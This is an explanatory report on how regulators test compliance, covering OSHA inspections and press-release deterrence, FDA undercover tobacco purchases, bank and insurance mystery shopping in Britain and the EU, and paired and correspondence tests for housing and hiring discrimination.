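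The same problem affects the estimate of 2.4 injuries, because the national study used these reports. After an inspection, an employer might keep fuller records, which would make inspections look less effective, or hide injuries to avoid another visit, which would make inspections look more effective. The researchers focused on serious injuries, which are harder to leave out. When they excluded workplaces that OSHA had cited for poor record-keeping, they found a slightly larger reduction. The California study avoided most of the problem by using compensation claims, and it also found a reduction of about 9 percent.

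### Deterrence when an inspection is unlikely

In 2026, 618 federal OSHA inspectors and 1,033 state inspectors were responsible for 12 million workplaces. These figures come from the AFL-CIO, the main federation of US trade unions, as reported in *Navigating the OSHA Enforcement Gap as Inspector Levels Hit Record Lows* (Gaulin, 2026). With this many inspectors, federal OSHA would need 191 years to inspect every workplace under its jurisdiction once.

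An average workplace therefore has a 1 in 191 chance, or about 0.5 percent, of being inspected in any year. If that chance stayed the same, the workplace would have about an 85 percent chance of going 30 years without an inspection.

Fines alone provide little deterrence at those odds. Watson puts the average fine at roughly $5,000, so an employer certain to be fined that amount if inspected faces an expected penalty of about $26 a year. At the same odds, the fine would have to be about $76,000 to make an employer spend $400 on a repair, as in the example of the kitchen in the invented city.

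Dangerous workplaces are more likely to be inspected than the average suggests. In the inspector general's audit, about 4.1 percent of warehouses got an inspection each year, and any worker can make one more likely by complaining. Employers may also not know the odds. Most have little experience of OSHA, so what they read about other companies could affect their behaviour more than the actual probability of inspection does.

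OSHA's press releases offer a way to test this. In 2009 it adopted a national policy of telling local newspapers and trade publications about inspections that led to large fines. The cutoff was $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Where it was $40,000, OSHA would normally publicise a $41,000 fine but not a $39,000 one, although the companies fined were probably much alike. Matthew Johnson, who also worked on the inspection studies, used this difference in publicity in a 2020 study.

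After a press release, inspectors found 73 percent fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). The effect weakened with distance but extended to about 50 kilometres, Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy reports. Serious accidents nearby also fell, so employers seem to have made their workplaces safer rather than just tidied up for inspectors.

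Johnson estimated that one press release improved compliance as much as 210 inspections. This figure is much less certain than the existence of an effect. An earlier draft, *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2017), gave a conservative estimate of at least 40 inspections. The comparison measures violations, not injuries, so it doesn't mean that one press release prevents as many injuries as 210 inspections.

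The improvement appeared only in areas with strong unions, whether or not the workplace itself was unionised. Johnson thinks this is because workers there can use bad publicity to demand safer conditions. Employers may also fear losing customers. Starbucks stopped doing business with one flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA issued a press release about the company.

Publicising a rare inspection can therefore influence many employers who are never inspected, but OSHA still needs inspectors to find the violations it publicises.

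### Fewer inspections and inspectors

OSHA carried out 23,531 inspections from April to September 2025, about 20 percent fewer than the 29,229 in the same months of 2024. These internal OSHA figures appear in a February 2026 letter to the Labor Department from Senator Elizabeth Warren and five other Democratic senators. *Apparent Downward Trend in OSHA Enforcement* (Deffebach, Kapoor and Keller, 2026) reports that citations for wilful violations, the most serious kind, fell by 42 percent. Penalties for these are about ten times higher than for other violations, so OSHA probably had fewer fines large enough for a press release.

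If each of the 5,698 missing inspections would have prevented 0.8 to 2.4 serious injuries, the drop would eventually lead to about 4,600 to 13,700 more serious injuries. The real number is probably lower, because the per-inspection estimates come from workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average. However, the calculation leaves out any loss of deterrence at other workplaces.

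The number of federal inspectors had also been falling, from 846 in February 2024 to 736 in June 2025, according to Mining Connection's *Inspector General Outlines ‘Significant Challenges’ Facing OSHA and MSHA* (2026). If the AFL-CIO counts inspectors in the same way, its figure of 618 would mean a fall of 27 percent since February 2024.

OSHA had not replied to the senators by late February 2026, but its head, David Keeling, had told Bloomberg Law he wanted to start filling 180 vacant inspector posts. A spokesperson said OSHA was trying to restart hiring despite a continuing freeze. Bloomberg Law attributed the losses to that freeze and to staff leaving.

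Keeling also plans more cooperation with employers. One existing scheme, the Voluntary Protection Program, exempts workplaces from some inspections if they pass an evaluation. Its members have injury rates well below their industry's average, but Levine told Congress that this is poor evidence that the scheme works, because workplaces need a below-average rate to join and stay in. If 100 average workplaces applied and the scheme had no effect, some would still have fewer injuries two years later by chance, and only those could become members.

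Keeling said that the only measure of success was preventing injuries and illnesses, not the number of inspections or citations. That is a sensible aim, and the random inspections show that progress towards it can be measured. But OSHA would need better injury data than employers have been sending, and inspections are one of the main ways to check those data.

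## Shops and banks: regulators posing as customers

Some regulators use mystery shoppers to check shops and banks because staff can change their behavior when they know an inspector is watching. A shopkeeper who sells cigarettes to teenagers can refuse them during an inspection, and a bank clerk who usually doesn't mention fees can explain them in full.

Test purchases of tobacco are the simplest case, because the shop either sells to an under-age buyer or refuses, and the sale breaks the law. A visit to a bank is harder to judge, because advice can sound good and still be wrong for the customer, and the shopper usually has to leave before signing anything.

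### Planning a mystery shop

The European Banking Authority's methodological guide for national supervisors, EBA (2021), divides a mystery shop into seven steps. A sample mortgage enquiry in the guide shows how most of the steps work.

The supervisor first sets a goal, such as checking whether lenders give customers the standardised information sheet that the law requires. It then picks a product and a sales channel, using complaints and gaps in its own knowledge to decide where the risk is highest. Third, it chooses the firms. To describe a whole market, it needs many firms and different kinds of branch, but if it has a specific concern, it may test a single bank.

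The sample shopper profile describes someone who has been through higher education but knows little about financial products. Shoppers' real circumstances should match the role as closely as possible so that they have less to memorise. Supervisors who suspect discrimination can also choose shoppers by ethnicity or gender, a method that paired tests use more systematically.

The fifth step is the scenario, in which a shopper who earns €25,000 a year wants to borrow €150,000 over 30 years to buy a €190,000 house. The shopper asks what the loan will cost per month and avoids technical terms. The shopper lets the employee explain the loan first and asks about the annual percentage rate or the fees only if the employee leaves them out. A shopper who asked about fees straight away would not learn whether the employee would have mentioned them. Shoppers must not trick staff into making a mistake.

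The sixth step is a questionnaire, ideally with fewer than 30 questions, most of them factual. For each piece of information, the shopper records whether the employee offered it unprompted, gave it on request or did not give it. Finally, the supervisor assesses the findings. It can then issue guidance, order a bank to change its practice or start proceedings. The EBA also recommends considering a second round of visits to check that the bank has improved. An outside company can handle the profile, scenario and questionnaire, but the EBA wants supervisors to carry out the other four steps themselves.

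### Test purchases of tobacco

US law forbids shops to sell tobacco, including e-cigarettes, to anyone under 21. The FDA pays states, tribes and private contractors to check the country's roughly 360,000 tobacco retailers. In what it calls an undercover buy, an under-age buyer working with an inspector tries to buy a tobacco product. According to the FDA's *Advisory and Enforcement Actions Against Industry for Selling Tobacco Products*, neither identifies themselves, and the retailer does not know an inspection is taking place. Other inspections, which use no under-age buyer, cover rules such as those on advertising.

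The most detailed figures come from the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Could Take Stronger Enforcement Action Against Tobacco Retailers* (2023). From 2010 to 2019, inspectors found violations in 118,725 inspections, or 10 percent, which implies a total of about 1.2 million. Undercover buys made up 63 percent of inspections. Inspectors visited 74 percent of the retailers in business in 2020 at least once, but coverage by state ranged from 32 percent in Nevada to 99 percent. The average retailer had three inspections in ten years, about two of which would have been undercover buys.

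The programme started small and grew quickly. CSP Daily News, a trade publication, reported that contractors had completed just over 25,000 inspections by the end of September 2011 and that 96 percent of retailers had passed. The remaining inspections average about 140,000 a year for the rest of the decade, with violations in about 10 percent of them.

The rise from 4 to 10 percent doesn't show that shops became more willing to sell to teenagers, because the inspections changed. The FDA at first concentrated on flavoured cigarettes, marketing and advertising, and stepped up its work on under-age sales from about 2013, according to a later article by CSP Daily News. Results from a separate federal programme, in which states test whether shops sell to minors, suggest that this early focus kept the first FDA figure low. CSP Daily News' *NATO Responds to FDA Retail Inspections Release* reported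 that 90.7 percent of retailers passed that test in fiscal 2010, so more than 9 percent failed. From 2016 the FDA also covered cigars and e-cigarettes, which then accounted for 59 percent of the products cited.

The 10 percent is also not an estimate for the average shop. Contractors have to consider areas near schools, poorer districts, and places where many young people use tobacco or say it is easy to get. They also revisit shops that have failed before. Both practices probably raise the share of visits that find a violation, as targeting did for illegal conversions in New York.

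Pandemic restrictions stopped minors and FDA staff from being together, so they could not attempt undercover buys. By contrast, kitchen inspectors in Maricopa County had been able to switch to video calls.

### Do test buyers resemble real ones?

A test buyer enters a shop that somebody else has chosen and makes one attempt. Real under-age customers can go where their friends have bought cigarettes, or to a clerk they know. They may carry a false identity card, and if one shop refuses they can try another. If one shop in ten sold to anyone who asked, a teenager who tried ten shops at random would have a 65 percent chance of finding one that did, and a teenager whose friends knew where to go might need only one attempt.

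Test purchases therefore probably understate how easily a determined teenager can buy tobacco. The buyer's apparent age could bias the result in either direction, since a clerk may refuse an obvious child but serve someone who could pass for 21. The tests are better suited to comparing shops or years, as long as the buyers look about the same age and follow the same rules each time.

A single undercover buy also can't show whether a shop always sells to under-age buyers or has one careless clerk. A shop that sells to one in ten under-age buyers will pass two undercover buys in a row 81 percent of the time. Follow-up visits help find persistent offenders, and inspectors returned within a year after 88 percent of inspections that found a violation.

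The HHS Office of Inspector General found that 79 percent of inspections with violations led only to a warning letter. The current fine for a second violation within 12 months is at most $365. If the next failed inspection comes more than a year later, the retailer can get another warning letter instead. A shop that sold to every under-age customer could therefore fail its two undercover buys in a decade and pay very little.

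The maximum fine rises to $14,602 for a sixth violation within 48 months, but the FDA often collected less than it asked for. Retailers with long records of violations paid 9 percent of their fines in full, compared with 60 percent for other retailers. Settlements or judges' decisions account for some of the unpaid amounts. The FDA can also order a repeat offender to stop selling tobacco for a time. It issued only 204 such orders in ten years, although even a ten-day ban would cost an average convenience store about $10,000 in tobacco sales.

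### Customers who never apply

Britain's nine largest providers of personal current accounts must offer basic bank accounts to people who have no UK account or don't qualify for another kind. These accounts have no overdraft and no fees for standard services. A bank can count the applications it rejects, but it may have no record of someone whom a clerk turned away before they applied. Surveys limited to people who remember applying can also miss them.

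The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British banks treat their customers, sent shoppers to see what happened in the first conversation. The FCA's *Basic Bank Accounts* (July 2026) covers 272 branch visits and 26 telephone calls to the nine providers. In half of these contacts, the shopper played someone in financial hardship who had no fixed address, passport or driving licence. In the other half, the shopper played someone who was going through bankruptcy but had standard identification. Both characters needed an account to receive money for everyday living costs.

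The FCA rated 28 percent of the contacts good or very good, 38 percent fair, 20 percent poor and 14 percent very poor.

| What the FCA found | Share of contacts |
|---|---|
| Staff mentioned basic accounts only after a prompt | 29% |
| Staff never mentioned them, even after a prompt | about 15% |
| Shopper had no clear route to apply directly | 62% |
| Staff did not properly respond to signs of vulnerability | almost 70% |
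| Shopper without standard identification did not learn clearly what else to use | 69% of those shoppers |

One employee told a shopper that they didn't think basic accounts were still available. An inspector would have been unlikely to discover this by reading the bank's procedures.

The FCA chose characters who clearly needed a basic account, so the 34 percent of contacts rated poor or very poor reflects how banks treated people for whom a bad conversation could mean having no account at all, not how they treat customers in general. The results also depended on the shoppers' acting, because the FCA gave the bank the benefit of the doubt when a shopper had not made a vulnerability obvious enough.

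The banks have agreed to improve, and their trade body, UK Finance, will review progress after six and 12 months and send the FCA a summary. The FCA will also monitor each bank's own plan. But summaries and plans are reported data, and they will not show when a clerk still forgets to mention basic accounts. Another round of mystery shopping with the same two characters would test this more directly.

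### Investment advice that looked better on paper

Between March and September 2012, the FCA's predecessor, the Financial Services Authority, sent shoppers to six large banks and building societies to ask for advice on investing £30,000 to £40,000. The FCA's *Assessing the quality of investment advice in the retail banking sector* (2013) reports the results of 231 of these mystery shops. In 11 percent, advisers gave unsuitable advice, and in another 15 percent they gathered too little information to know whether their advice was suitable.

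A market research company recruited ordinary people, who did not know they were working for the regulator. They had an investment goal but no script, and they answered questions about their finances truthfully. Each person visited a firm only once and did at most two mystery shops, which limited each person's influence on the results. The shoppers recorded every meeting and collected every document, and the regulator's staff judged the advice.

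This division of work matters because a customer often can't tell whether advice is suitable. One adviser learned that a shopper owed about £9,000 on credit cards and was making only the minimum payments, then recommended investing instead of paying off the debt. The interest on the debt would probably have exceeded the return on the investment. A shopper with no financial training could have left satisfied and given the adviser the highest rating for clarity.

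The recordings also showed that some of the banks' records were wrong. One woman said she wanted to invest for three years and then go on an exotic holiday. Her adviser wrote in the report that she wanted to invest for at least five years, which made a medium- to long-term product look reasonable. Another adviser entered a term of 20 years so that the bank's software would allow a riskier investment, but told the customer he could take the money out after three.

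A compliance team that checked only these files would have seen customers with long horizons in long-term products, and staff handling a later complaint could have been misled in the same way. In 17 percent of the mystery shops, the written report was misleading or failed to explain possible disadvantages. The most common problem was that the report did not match the conversation, which the regulator could detect because it had a record that the adviser had not written.

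The 11 percent figure for unsuitable advice depended strongly on the choice of scenario. Only about 10 percent of the shoppers, or some 23, asked to invest for three or four years, but most of them received unsuitable advice, so they must account for about half of all the unsuitable cases. If half of the shoppers had asked for this short term, the unsuitable share would have been nearly 30 percent. The regulator limited its use of this scenario because good advice would often have been to keep the money in a deposit account, leaving no investment recommendation to assess.

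The 2012 and 2026 exercises can't show whether British banks have improved, because the regulator tested different things and used different standards. In 2012 it tested advice to people with savings, and the two kinds of poor advice together came to 26 percent. In 2026 it tested access for people without a bank account, and 34 percent of contacts were poor.

### Leaving before the sale

A mystery shopper can buy tobacco with cash, but a bank must verify a new customer's identity under money-laundering rules, so a shopper who completed the sale would usually have to give their real name. Borrowing money could also affect the shopper's credit record, and some national laws do not let shoppers sign contracts. A few supervisors have still had shoppers open real accounts or sign loan agreements, according to the EBA's earlier survey of supervisors' methods.

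Most exercises stop sooner, which can make it hard to say whether a bank has broken a rule. The EBA's *Report on Its Mystery Shopping Exercise into Personal Loans and Payment Accounts* (2023) covers 340 contacts with 37 financial institutions, 250 in person and 90 online. Among shoppers asking about payment accounts, 63 percent in person and 69 percent online did not receive the required document listing the fees.

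By law, customers must get this document before they enter into a contract, and some banks might have handed it over at the next meeting. Similarly, lenders must provide the standard information on loans "in good time", a phrase the rules don't define. The missing documents still show a problem for consumers, who need to see the fees early to compare banks, but they don't prove that two-thirds of these sales would have been unlawful.

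Other findings depended less on timing. Some lenders added their fees to the loan without the customer's explicit consent. Staff explicitly offered a basic account in only 11 percent of cases. Online chats rarely provided information about a specific loan, and telephone calls were more useful than emails. MFSA (2024) reported that shoppers in Malta, one of the countries taking part, made 50 loan enquiries and that several banks later improved their service on the regulator's advice.

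The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) also tried to judge whether products suited the shoppers. Its first joint exercise tested sales of life insurance that also serves as an investment. Shoppers visited insurers, banks, brokers and post offices in eight countries between January and November 2024 (EIOPA, 2025). The full results are in EIOPA's *Uncovering the IBIP Sales Process* (2025).

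EIOPA counted 454 of 568 visits as valid and excluded those that did not lead to a detailed discussion of such a product. The exclusion makes sense for a study of how sellers present a product, but it removes some customers who did not get what they came for, the group that mattered most in the British study of basic accounts. National supervisors could judge at least one aspect of suitability in 377 of the valid visits. In the rest, they lacked information that might not have existed yet, since customers often choose the investments inside a policy only when they buy it.

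EIOPA's most favourable figure is that 84 percent of the products matched at least one of the shopper's needs. This is a low bar, because a product with an independent 31 percent chance of meeting each of five needs would meet at least one of them 84 percent of the time. EIOPA found that only 29 percent of the products fitted the shopper's goal for returns, and 44 percent had a suitable holding period.

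Supervisors could not record the visits, so the findings on what sellers asked and explained rely on shoppers' answers to a questionnaire. Shoppers often believed they had received detailed advice when the lack of a written summary showed they had not. Neither their impression of having been well advised nor the length of the visit correlated with whether the product suited them. EIOPA does not use the results to decide whether particular firms broke the rules.

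A mystery shop can also leave the cause of bad advice unclear. The British regulator suspected in 2013 that sales incentives were partly to blame for unsuitable recommendations. EIOPA's follow-up in 2026 found that commissions did not appear to be the main reason, because the products sellers offered usually carried about the same commission as the alternatives. A circular to Greek insurers, *ΕΓΚΥΚΛΙΟΣ ΑΡΙΘΜ. 25 292* (2026), summarises this finding and notes that EIOPA considers it only indicative.

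### How many visits make a reliable score?

A shopper may happen to meet a bank's best clerk or its worst. Banks have complained to supervisors that a single visit does not always reflect their usual practice. More visits reduce this problem, and the number needed depends on what the regulator wants to know.

The FCA's 298 contacts are quite informative about the national average. If they were a simple random sample, the margin of error around the 34 percent would be about 5 percentage points. But the average provider had only 33 contacts. If one bank also scored 34 percent, its true figure could plausibly be between 18 and 50 percent. The FCA published no results for individual firms, and samples of this size would support only a rough ranking. The EBA's exercise had about nine contacts per institution, spread over two products.

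Finn and Kayandé (1999), in *Unmasking a Phantom*, used generalizability theory to study the reliability of mystery shopping. The theory separates the variation in scores into parts, such as lasting differences between shops and differences between visits to the same shop. A simple version of the calculation shows why the number of visits matters:

reliability of an average score = n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

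Here n is the number of visits to each branch, and r is the share of the variation in single-visit scores that comes from lasting differences between branches. A reliability of 1 would mean that average scores differ only because of those lasting differences. The two values of r in the table are invented.

| Visits per branch | Reliability if r = 0.1 | Reliability if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
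| 3 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| 36 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

If service varies a lot from one clerk to the next, a head office that bases bonuses on three visits to each branch is mostly rewarding luck. More visits reduce the role of luck, but they don't correct an error that all shoppers share. If every shopper mistakes a sales pitch for advice, a thousand visits will produce a precise estimate that is still wrong.

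### What shoppers remember

Taking detailed notes at a bank counter may arouse suspicion, so mystery shoppers often have to remember the conversation until they leave. *Mystery Customer Research* (Morrison, Colman and Preston, 1997) draws on cognitive psychology to identify where mistakes can arise. Shoppers may fail to notice something, forget it before they reach the questionnaire or recall it wrongly when they answer.

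Visits in the EIOPA exercise lasted 42 minutes on average, which is a lot of conversation to remember. A shopper can check afterwards whether they received a document, but must rely on memory and judgement to decide whether the seller explained the costs in enough detail. They may also give a friendly seller a better mark for the same explanation.

The EBA guide recommends short questionnaires partly for this reason. It also suggests sending two people or having an experienced supervisor help the shopper fill in the answers after the visit. Two people can divide what they need to remember, though they may talk each other into the same mistake. Recording is better where the law allows it, because someone else can check the result and hear things the shopper did not know were important.

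The guide recommends financially experienced shoppers, who can report terms accurately and ask good follow-up questions. But they may find it harder to play a customer who doesn't know what an annual percentage rate is. The British exercise of 2012 avoided this problem by using ordinary customers and having experts assess the recordings.

### Staff and money

National supervisors told the EBA that their mystery-shopping teams ranged from two to 20 people and that whole exercises took from a month to more than a year. They distinguished "light" shopping, such as checking a website, which takes up to a working day, from "heavy" shopping, in which someone speaks to staff under a false pretext. Heavy shopping needs at least two weeks of preparation. In small countries, bank employees may recognise a supervisor's own staff at once, which is a good reason to hire an outside company.

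The FCA hired outside companies for three mystery shopping exercises that began in 2014. According to the FCA's *Freedom of Information* reply (2015), they cost £143,651 for mortgages, £64,846 for retail banking and £32,400 for investments. The reply doesn't give the number of visits, so we can't tell whether the mortgage exercise cost more per visit or just involved more visits.

By a rough estimate, the FDA's contracts for US tobacco inspections cost less than $400 per inspection. The agency had awarded just over $430 million in contracts by the time of the inspector general's 2023 report, and contractors had carried out about 1.2 million inspections by the end of 2019. Some of the money paid for inspections after 2019. The estimate excludes the cost of the FDA's own staff, who review the evidence and pursue penalties. In fiscal 2025 the agency committed $143.8 million to all its tobacco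 compliance and enforcement, which also covers manufacturers and importers, according to the FDA's *Tobacco Regulation Activities*.

Inspection contracts had totaled $605 million by July 2026. The latest awards the FDA lists under current contracts add up to about $45 million, or roughly $125 for each tobacco retailer in the country. The money is unevenly spread. New York's latest award of $1.08 million is slightly smaller than West Virginia's, although New York has about 11 times as many people.

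EIOPA's second joint exercise will test online sales of non-life insurance, such as car or home cover, in ten countries. EIOPA (2026) expects to publish the results in the first half of 2027. Mystery shoppers working online don't have to travel, and they can save each page instead of relying on memory. They may still have to stop when the purchase requires a real name and a payment.

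## Housing and hiring: paired tests for discrimination

Associated Press' *Housing Discrimination* (2013) describes two testers' visits to a US rental agent as an example of what a federal study found. The first tester, an Asian woman, asked about a two-bedroom unit she had seen advertised. The agent said it was available and showed it to her, but offered nothing else. A couple of hours later, the same agent told the second tester, a white woman, about that unit and four more two-bedroom units in other places.

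The first woman had no reason to complain. If she had been a mystery shopper, she might have given the agent good marks, and an inspector reading the agent's files would have found nothing wrong with her viewing. The unequal treatment is visible only in a comparison of the two visits, which a paired test provides.

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has used paired tests since 1977. HUD's *Housing Discrimination Today* (2015) describes how researchers draw a random sample of housing advertisements and send two testers to ask about each one. They assign both testers an income that easily covers the rent or price, slightly higher for the minority tester, and usually decide at random who goes first. The testers don't talk to each other during the test, and each fills in a form about what the agent said and showed them.

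Paired testing compares two visits with each other, so it doesn't require anyone to decide what good service would have been, as mystery shopping for bank advice does.

### Gross and net measures

A single pair of visits proves little, because another customer may have taken a flat between them or the agent may have been in a hurry during one. Researchers therefore run many pairs and count the results in two ways. The gross measure is the share of tests in which the agent favoured the white tester. The net measure is that share minus the share in which the agent favoured the minority tester.

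The table uses figures for renters from HUD's 2012 study, as published by the National Low Income Housing Coalition (NLIHC).

| Outcome and minority tester | White tester favoured (gross) | Equal | Minority tester favoured | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told about more units: Black | 27.5% | 54.0% | 18.5% | 9.0 |
| Told about more units: Hispanic | 29.1% | 54.7% | 16.2% | 12.9 |
| Told about more units: Asian | 27.0% | 54.9% | 18.1% | 8.9 |
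| Shown more units: Black | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% | 2.8 |
| Shown more units: Hispanic | 18.9% | 68.2% | 12.9% | 6.0 |
| Shown more units: Asian | 20.4% | 64.7% | 14.9% | 5.5 |

In 1,000 tests with a Black renter, agents would tell the white tester about more units 275 times and the Black tester about more units 185 times. If all 185 were due to luck, luck should also have favoured the white tester about 185 times, leaving 90 tests that it can't explain. But some agents may prefer Black tenants, for instance in mostly Black neighbourhoods. Luck would then account for fewer than 185 tests on each side, and more than 90 would reflect discrimination against Black renters. The net measure (90) is therefore a lower bound on that discrimination, while the gross measure (275) is usually too high.

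In its 2000 study, HUD added a third tester in two metropolitan areas to estimate how often agents treated testers differently by chance. After a white and a minority tester had visited an agent, a third tester of the same race as one of them visited the same agent. Differences in treatment between the two testers of the same race can't be due to race. These differences were about as common as tests favouring the minority tester, so most or all of the results favouring minority testers probably occurred by chance.

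Combining several outcomes makes the gross measure even less reliable, because each one may differ at random. On an overall measure of treatment in 2012, agents favoured the white homebuyer in 40.7 percent of tests and the Black homebuyer in 30.9 percent, a net difference of under 10 percentage points.

### What the 2012 study found

The study included 8,047 paired tests in 28 metropolitan areas, 4,838 for rentals and 3,209 for sales, according to HUD's *Paired Testing and the Housing Discrimination Studies* (2014). Agents rarely refused to meet minority testers and nearly always told them about at least one home. The main difference was in how many homes agents mentioned and showed. The table gives the shortfall compared with white testers, as reported in *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* (Turner, Santos and colleagues, 2013).

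| Minority testers | Renters: told about | Renters: shown | Buyers: told about | Buyers: shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 11.4% fewer | 4.2% fewer | 17.0% fewer | 17.7% fewer |
| Hispanic | 12.5% fewer | 7.5% fewer | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Asian | 9.8% fewer | 6.6% fewer | 15.5% fewer | 18.8% fewer |

This meant that a Black renter heard about one fewer unit for every five visits, and a Black or Asian buyer heard about one fewer home for every two visits. Nobody could notice this gap from their own visits, so Turner and colleagues recommend that enforcement not rely mainly on complaints.

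Open refusals used to be much more common. In 30 percent of the 1977 tests that paired Black and white renters, agents told only the white renter that the advertised unit was available, a net figure of 19 points. By 2012, the gross figure was 5 percent and the net figure was zero. The gap in the number of homes agents showed to buyers changed much less, from a net 10 points in favor of white testers in 1977 to 9 in 2012. Among renters, this gap grew from 6 points in 1977 to 19 in 1989, possibly because agents who would once have turned Black renters away now showed them fewer units. The methods changed between studies, so these comparisons are approximate.

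The study probably understates discrimination. The testers were clearly well qualified, and earlier research suggests that people with weaker finances face more discrimination. All the homes came from public advertisements, so the study missed landlords who avoid advertising. The tests also stopped after the first inquiry, because testers can't legally put false information in a rental or loan application. Mystery shoppers leave a bank before signing for much the same reason.

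Some agents may not have known a tester's race. The researchers had coders guess each tester's race from their name, a recording of their voice and, for the in-person stage, a photograph. Agents showed fewer homes to minority testers whose race the coders could easily identify than to those the coders mistook for white.

The Associated Press reported that the study cost $9 million, which is about $1,100 per paired test, or $560 per tester. An average US tobacco inspection costs less than $400. The study's cost includes design and analysis, but HUD also had to pay two testers for each test because one person alone could not detect a difference in treatment.

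### Hidden cameras on Long Island

National studies measure a market and, by design, accuse no one. *Long Island Divided*, which the newspaper Newsday published in 2019 after a three-year investigation, instead accused individual estate agents in the suburbs east of New York City. Newsday sent 25 testers with hidden cameras to ask agents for help buying a house. Two fair housing experts separately reviewed the tests that seemed to show unequal treatment, and Newsday counted a case only if both saw evidence of a violation.

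| Minority tester | Paired tests | Evidence of worse treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 39 | 49% |
| Hispanic | 31 | 39% |
| Asian | 16 | 19% |
| All | 86 | 40% |

With so few tests, these percentages are imprecise. The figure for Asian testers is based on three cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 46 percent. The percentages are also closer to gross measures than net ones, because they don't subtract tests in which the white tester fared worse. The experts' review should have removed some differences due to chance, but it also involved judgement. Because HUD's figures are net, comparing the 49 percent with them wouldn't show that Long Island was five times worse than the country.

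The recordings captured differences in treatment that counts of homes can't show. One agent told a Black customer that people in Brentwood, a mostly Hispanic and Black community, were the nicest, but advised the white customer to look up gang-related events there. Another agent refused to take a Black customer to see houses without proof that a lender had approved a mortgage. A month earlier, the same agent had asked a white customer with no such approval when they could start looking at houses.

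The testers had not noticed the unequal treatment. One Black tester, a professor of public health, met seven agents and learned only afterwards that three had apparently treated her worse than her white counterpart.

Newsday tested each agent only once, so it could not say how any of them usually behaved. Enforcement agencies normally run several pairs on the same agent before bringing a case, to reduce the risk that a difference in treatment was due to chance. Researchers can repeat the test more cheaply when they are testing a large company.

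### 83,000 job applications

In a correspondence study, researchers send written applications from invented people. They can assign names to suitable applications at random, which they can't do with a live tester's race, and they don't have to train anyone to act. For rental housing, an email is enough. In a HUD study of same-sex couples, researchers sent 6,833 pairs of emails to landlords in 50 markets. Landlords favoured heterosexual couples over gay male couples in 15.9 percent of tests and over lesbian couples in 15.6 percent, but the net difference was statistically significant only for the men. Correspondence studies measure only the first reply, not how applicants are treated at a viewing or an interview.

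Kline, Rose and Walters ran the largest US study of hiring, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). Between 2019 and 2021 they sent 83,643 applications to 108 large companies. They aimed to send eight applications to each of 125 entry-level vacancies per company, with every vacancy in a different county. They sent the applications in pairs, one with a distinctively Black name and the other with a distinctively white name. Software assigned the other details, such as work history, at random.

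Employers tried to contact 25.1 percent of applicants with white names within 30 days and 23.0 percent of those with Black names. After adjusting for other characteristics, the gap was 2.1 percentage points, or roughly one lost contact for every 48 applications. Older studies typically found larger proportional gaps. This may be because very large employers discriminate less and because these applicants had a high overall contact rate.

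Companies differ widely around the average gap, but it takes many applications to detect those differences. If outcomes were independent, the margin of error for a company's gap would be about 60 percentage points with eight applications to one vacancy and about 5 with 1,000 applications. The real margins are narrower because applicants to the same vacancy face the same recruiter, but a company with an average gap would still be hard to tell from one with none.

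Kline and colleagues therefore combined each company's result with the pattern across all 108. If many companies discriminate, a large gap at one of them is less likely to be a fluke. They identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, of which only about one should be a false positive. These 23 accounted for nearly 40 percent of the contacts that Black applicants lost in the experiment.

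For gender, the average gap was close to zero, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. The standard deviation between companies was 2.7 points, more than the 1.9 for race. An average gap of zero can therefore mean that no company discriminates or that companies discriminate in opposite directions.

Two years later, Kline, Rose and Walters (2024), in *A Discrimination Report Card*, named and graded 97 of the companies. They generally put one company above another only if they were at least 80 percent confident of the order. This rule produced three grades, and only two companies got the worst. The average gap was 24 percent in the worst group and 3 percent in the best. As with scores for bank branches, the data could distinguish the best companies from the worst but could not support a detailed ranking.

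Adding information about each company's industry produced four grades and put nine companies in the worst grade. Industry explains more than half of the variation, so this should make the grades more accurate on average. But a company's grade then depends partly on how its competitors behave. That is reasonable when choosing whom to investigate, but unfair if the grade is treated as a verdict. Kline and colleagues say the grades are not a legal assessment.

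### Heckman and Siegelman's objection

The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman argued in 1993 that paired tests can find discrimination where there is none, or miss it where it exists. Part of their objection was that live testers matched on age and assigned income may still differ in confidence or dress. Testers who know the study's purpose may also expect bad treatment and behave differently.

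In its 2000 study, HUD recorded some of the testers' real characteristics, such as income and education, and found that adjusting for them had little effect on the results. Unrecorded differences between testers could still have affected the results. Written applications from invented applicants avoid this problem because there is no tester whose manner or clothes could influence the response.

The other part of the objection applies even to written applications. A résumé leaves much unsaid, and an employer may believe that the unstated qualities vary more in one group than in another, even if the average is the same. Suppose an employer wants people above a certain standard of productivity and estimates each applicant's chance of meeting it:

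chance of meeting the standard = Φ((expected productivity − standard) ÷ spread)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance from the average into a probability. In this invented example, the spread is 1 for group A and 1.25 for group B.

| Résumé | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Weak: expected productivity 1 point below the standard | 16% | 21% |
| Strong: expected productivity 1 point above the standard | 84% | 79% |

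If contact rates followed these chances, a study using only weak résumés would find a 5-point gap against group A, and one using only strong résumés would find a 5-point gap against group B. The researcher's choice of résumés alone would determine which group appeared disadvantaged, even though the employer applies one standard to everyone and believes the groups are equally productive on average.

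*Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2012) showed how to correct for this if a study includes applicants with different qualifications. The correction assumes that a better qualification adds the same amount to expected productivity in both groups. If better qualifications raise contact rates less for one group, that group's spread must be larger.

In the example, going from a weak to a strong résumé moves group A from −1 to +1 on the scale inside Φ, a rise of 2. Group B moves from −0.8 to +0.8, a rise of 1.6. Dividing 2 by 1.6 gives 1.25, the true ratio of the spreads. After the researcher adjusts for this ratio, no gap remains, which is correct because the employer treats average applicants alike. The method works only if the résumés vary in qualifications that affect hiring, and many studies send only résumés of similar quality.

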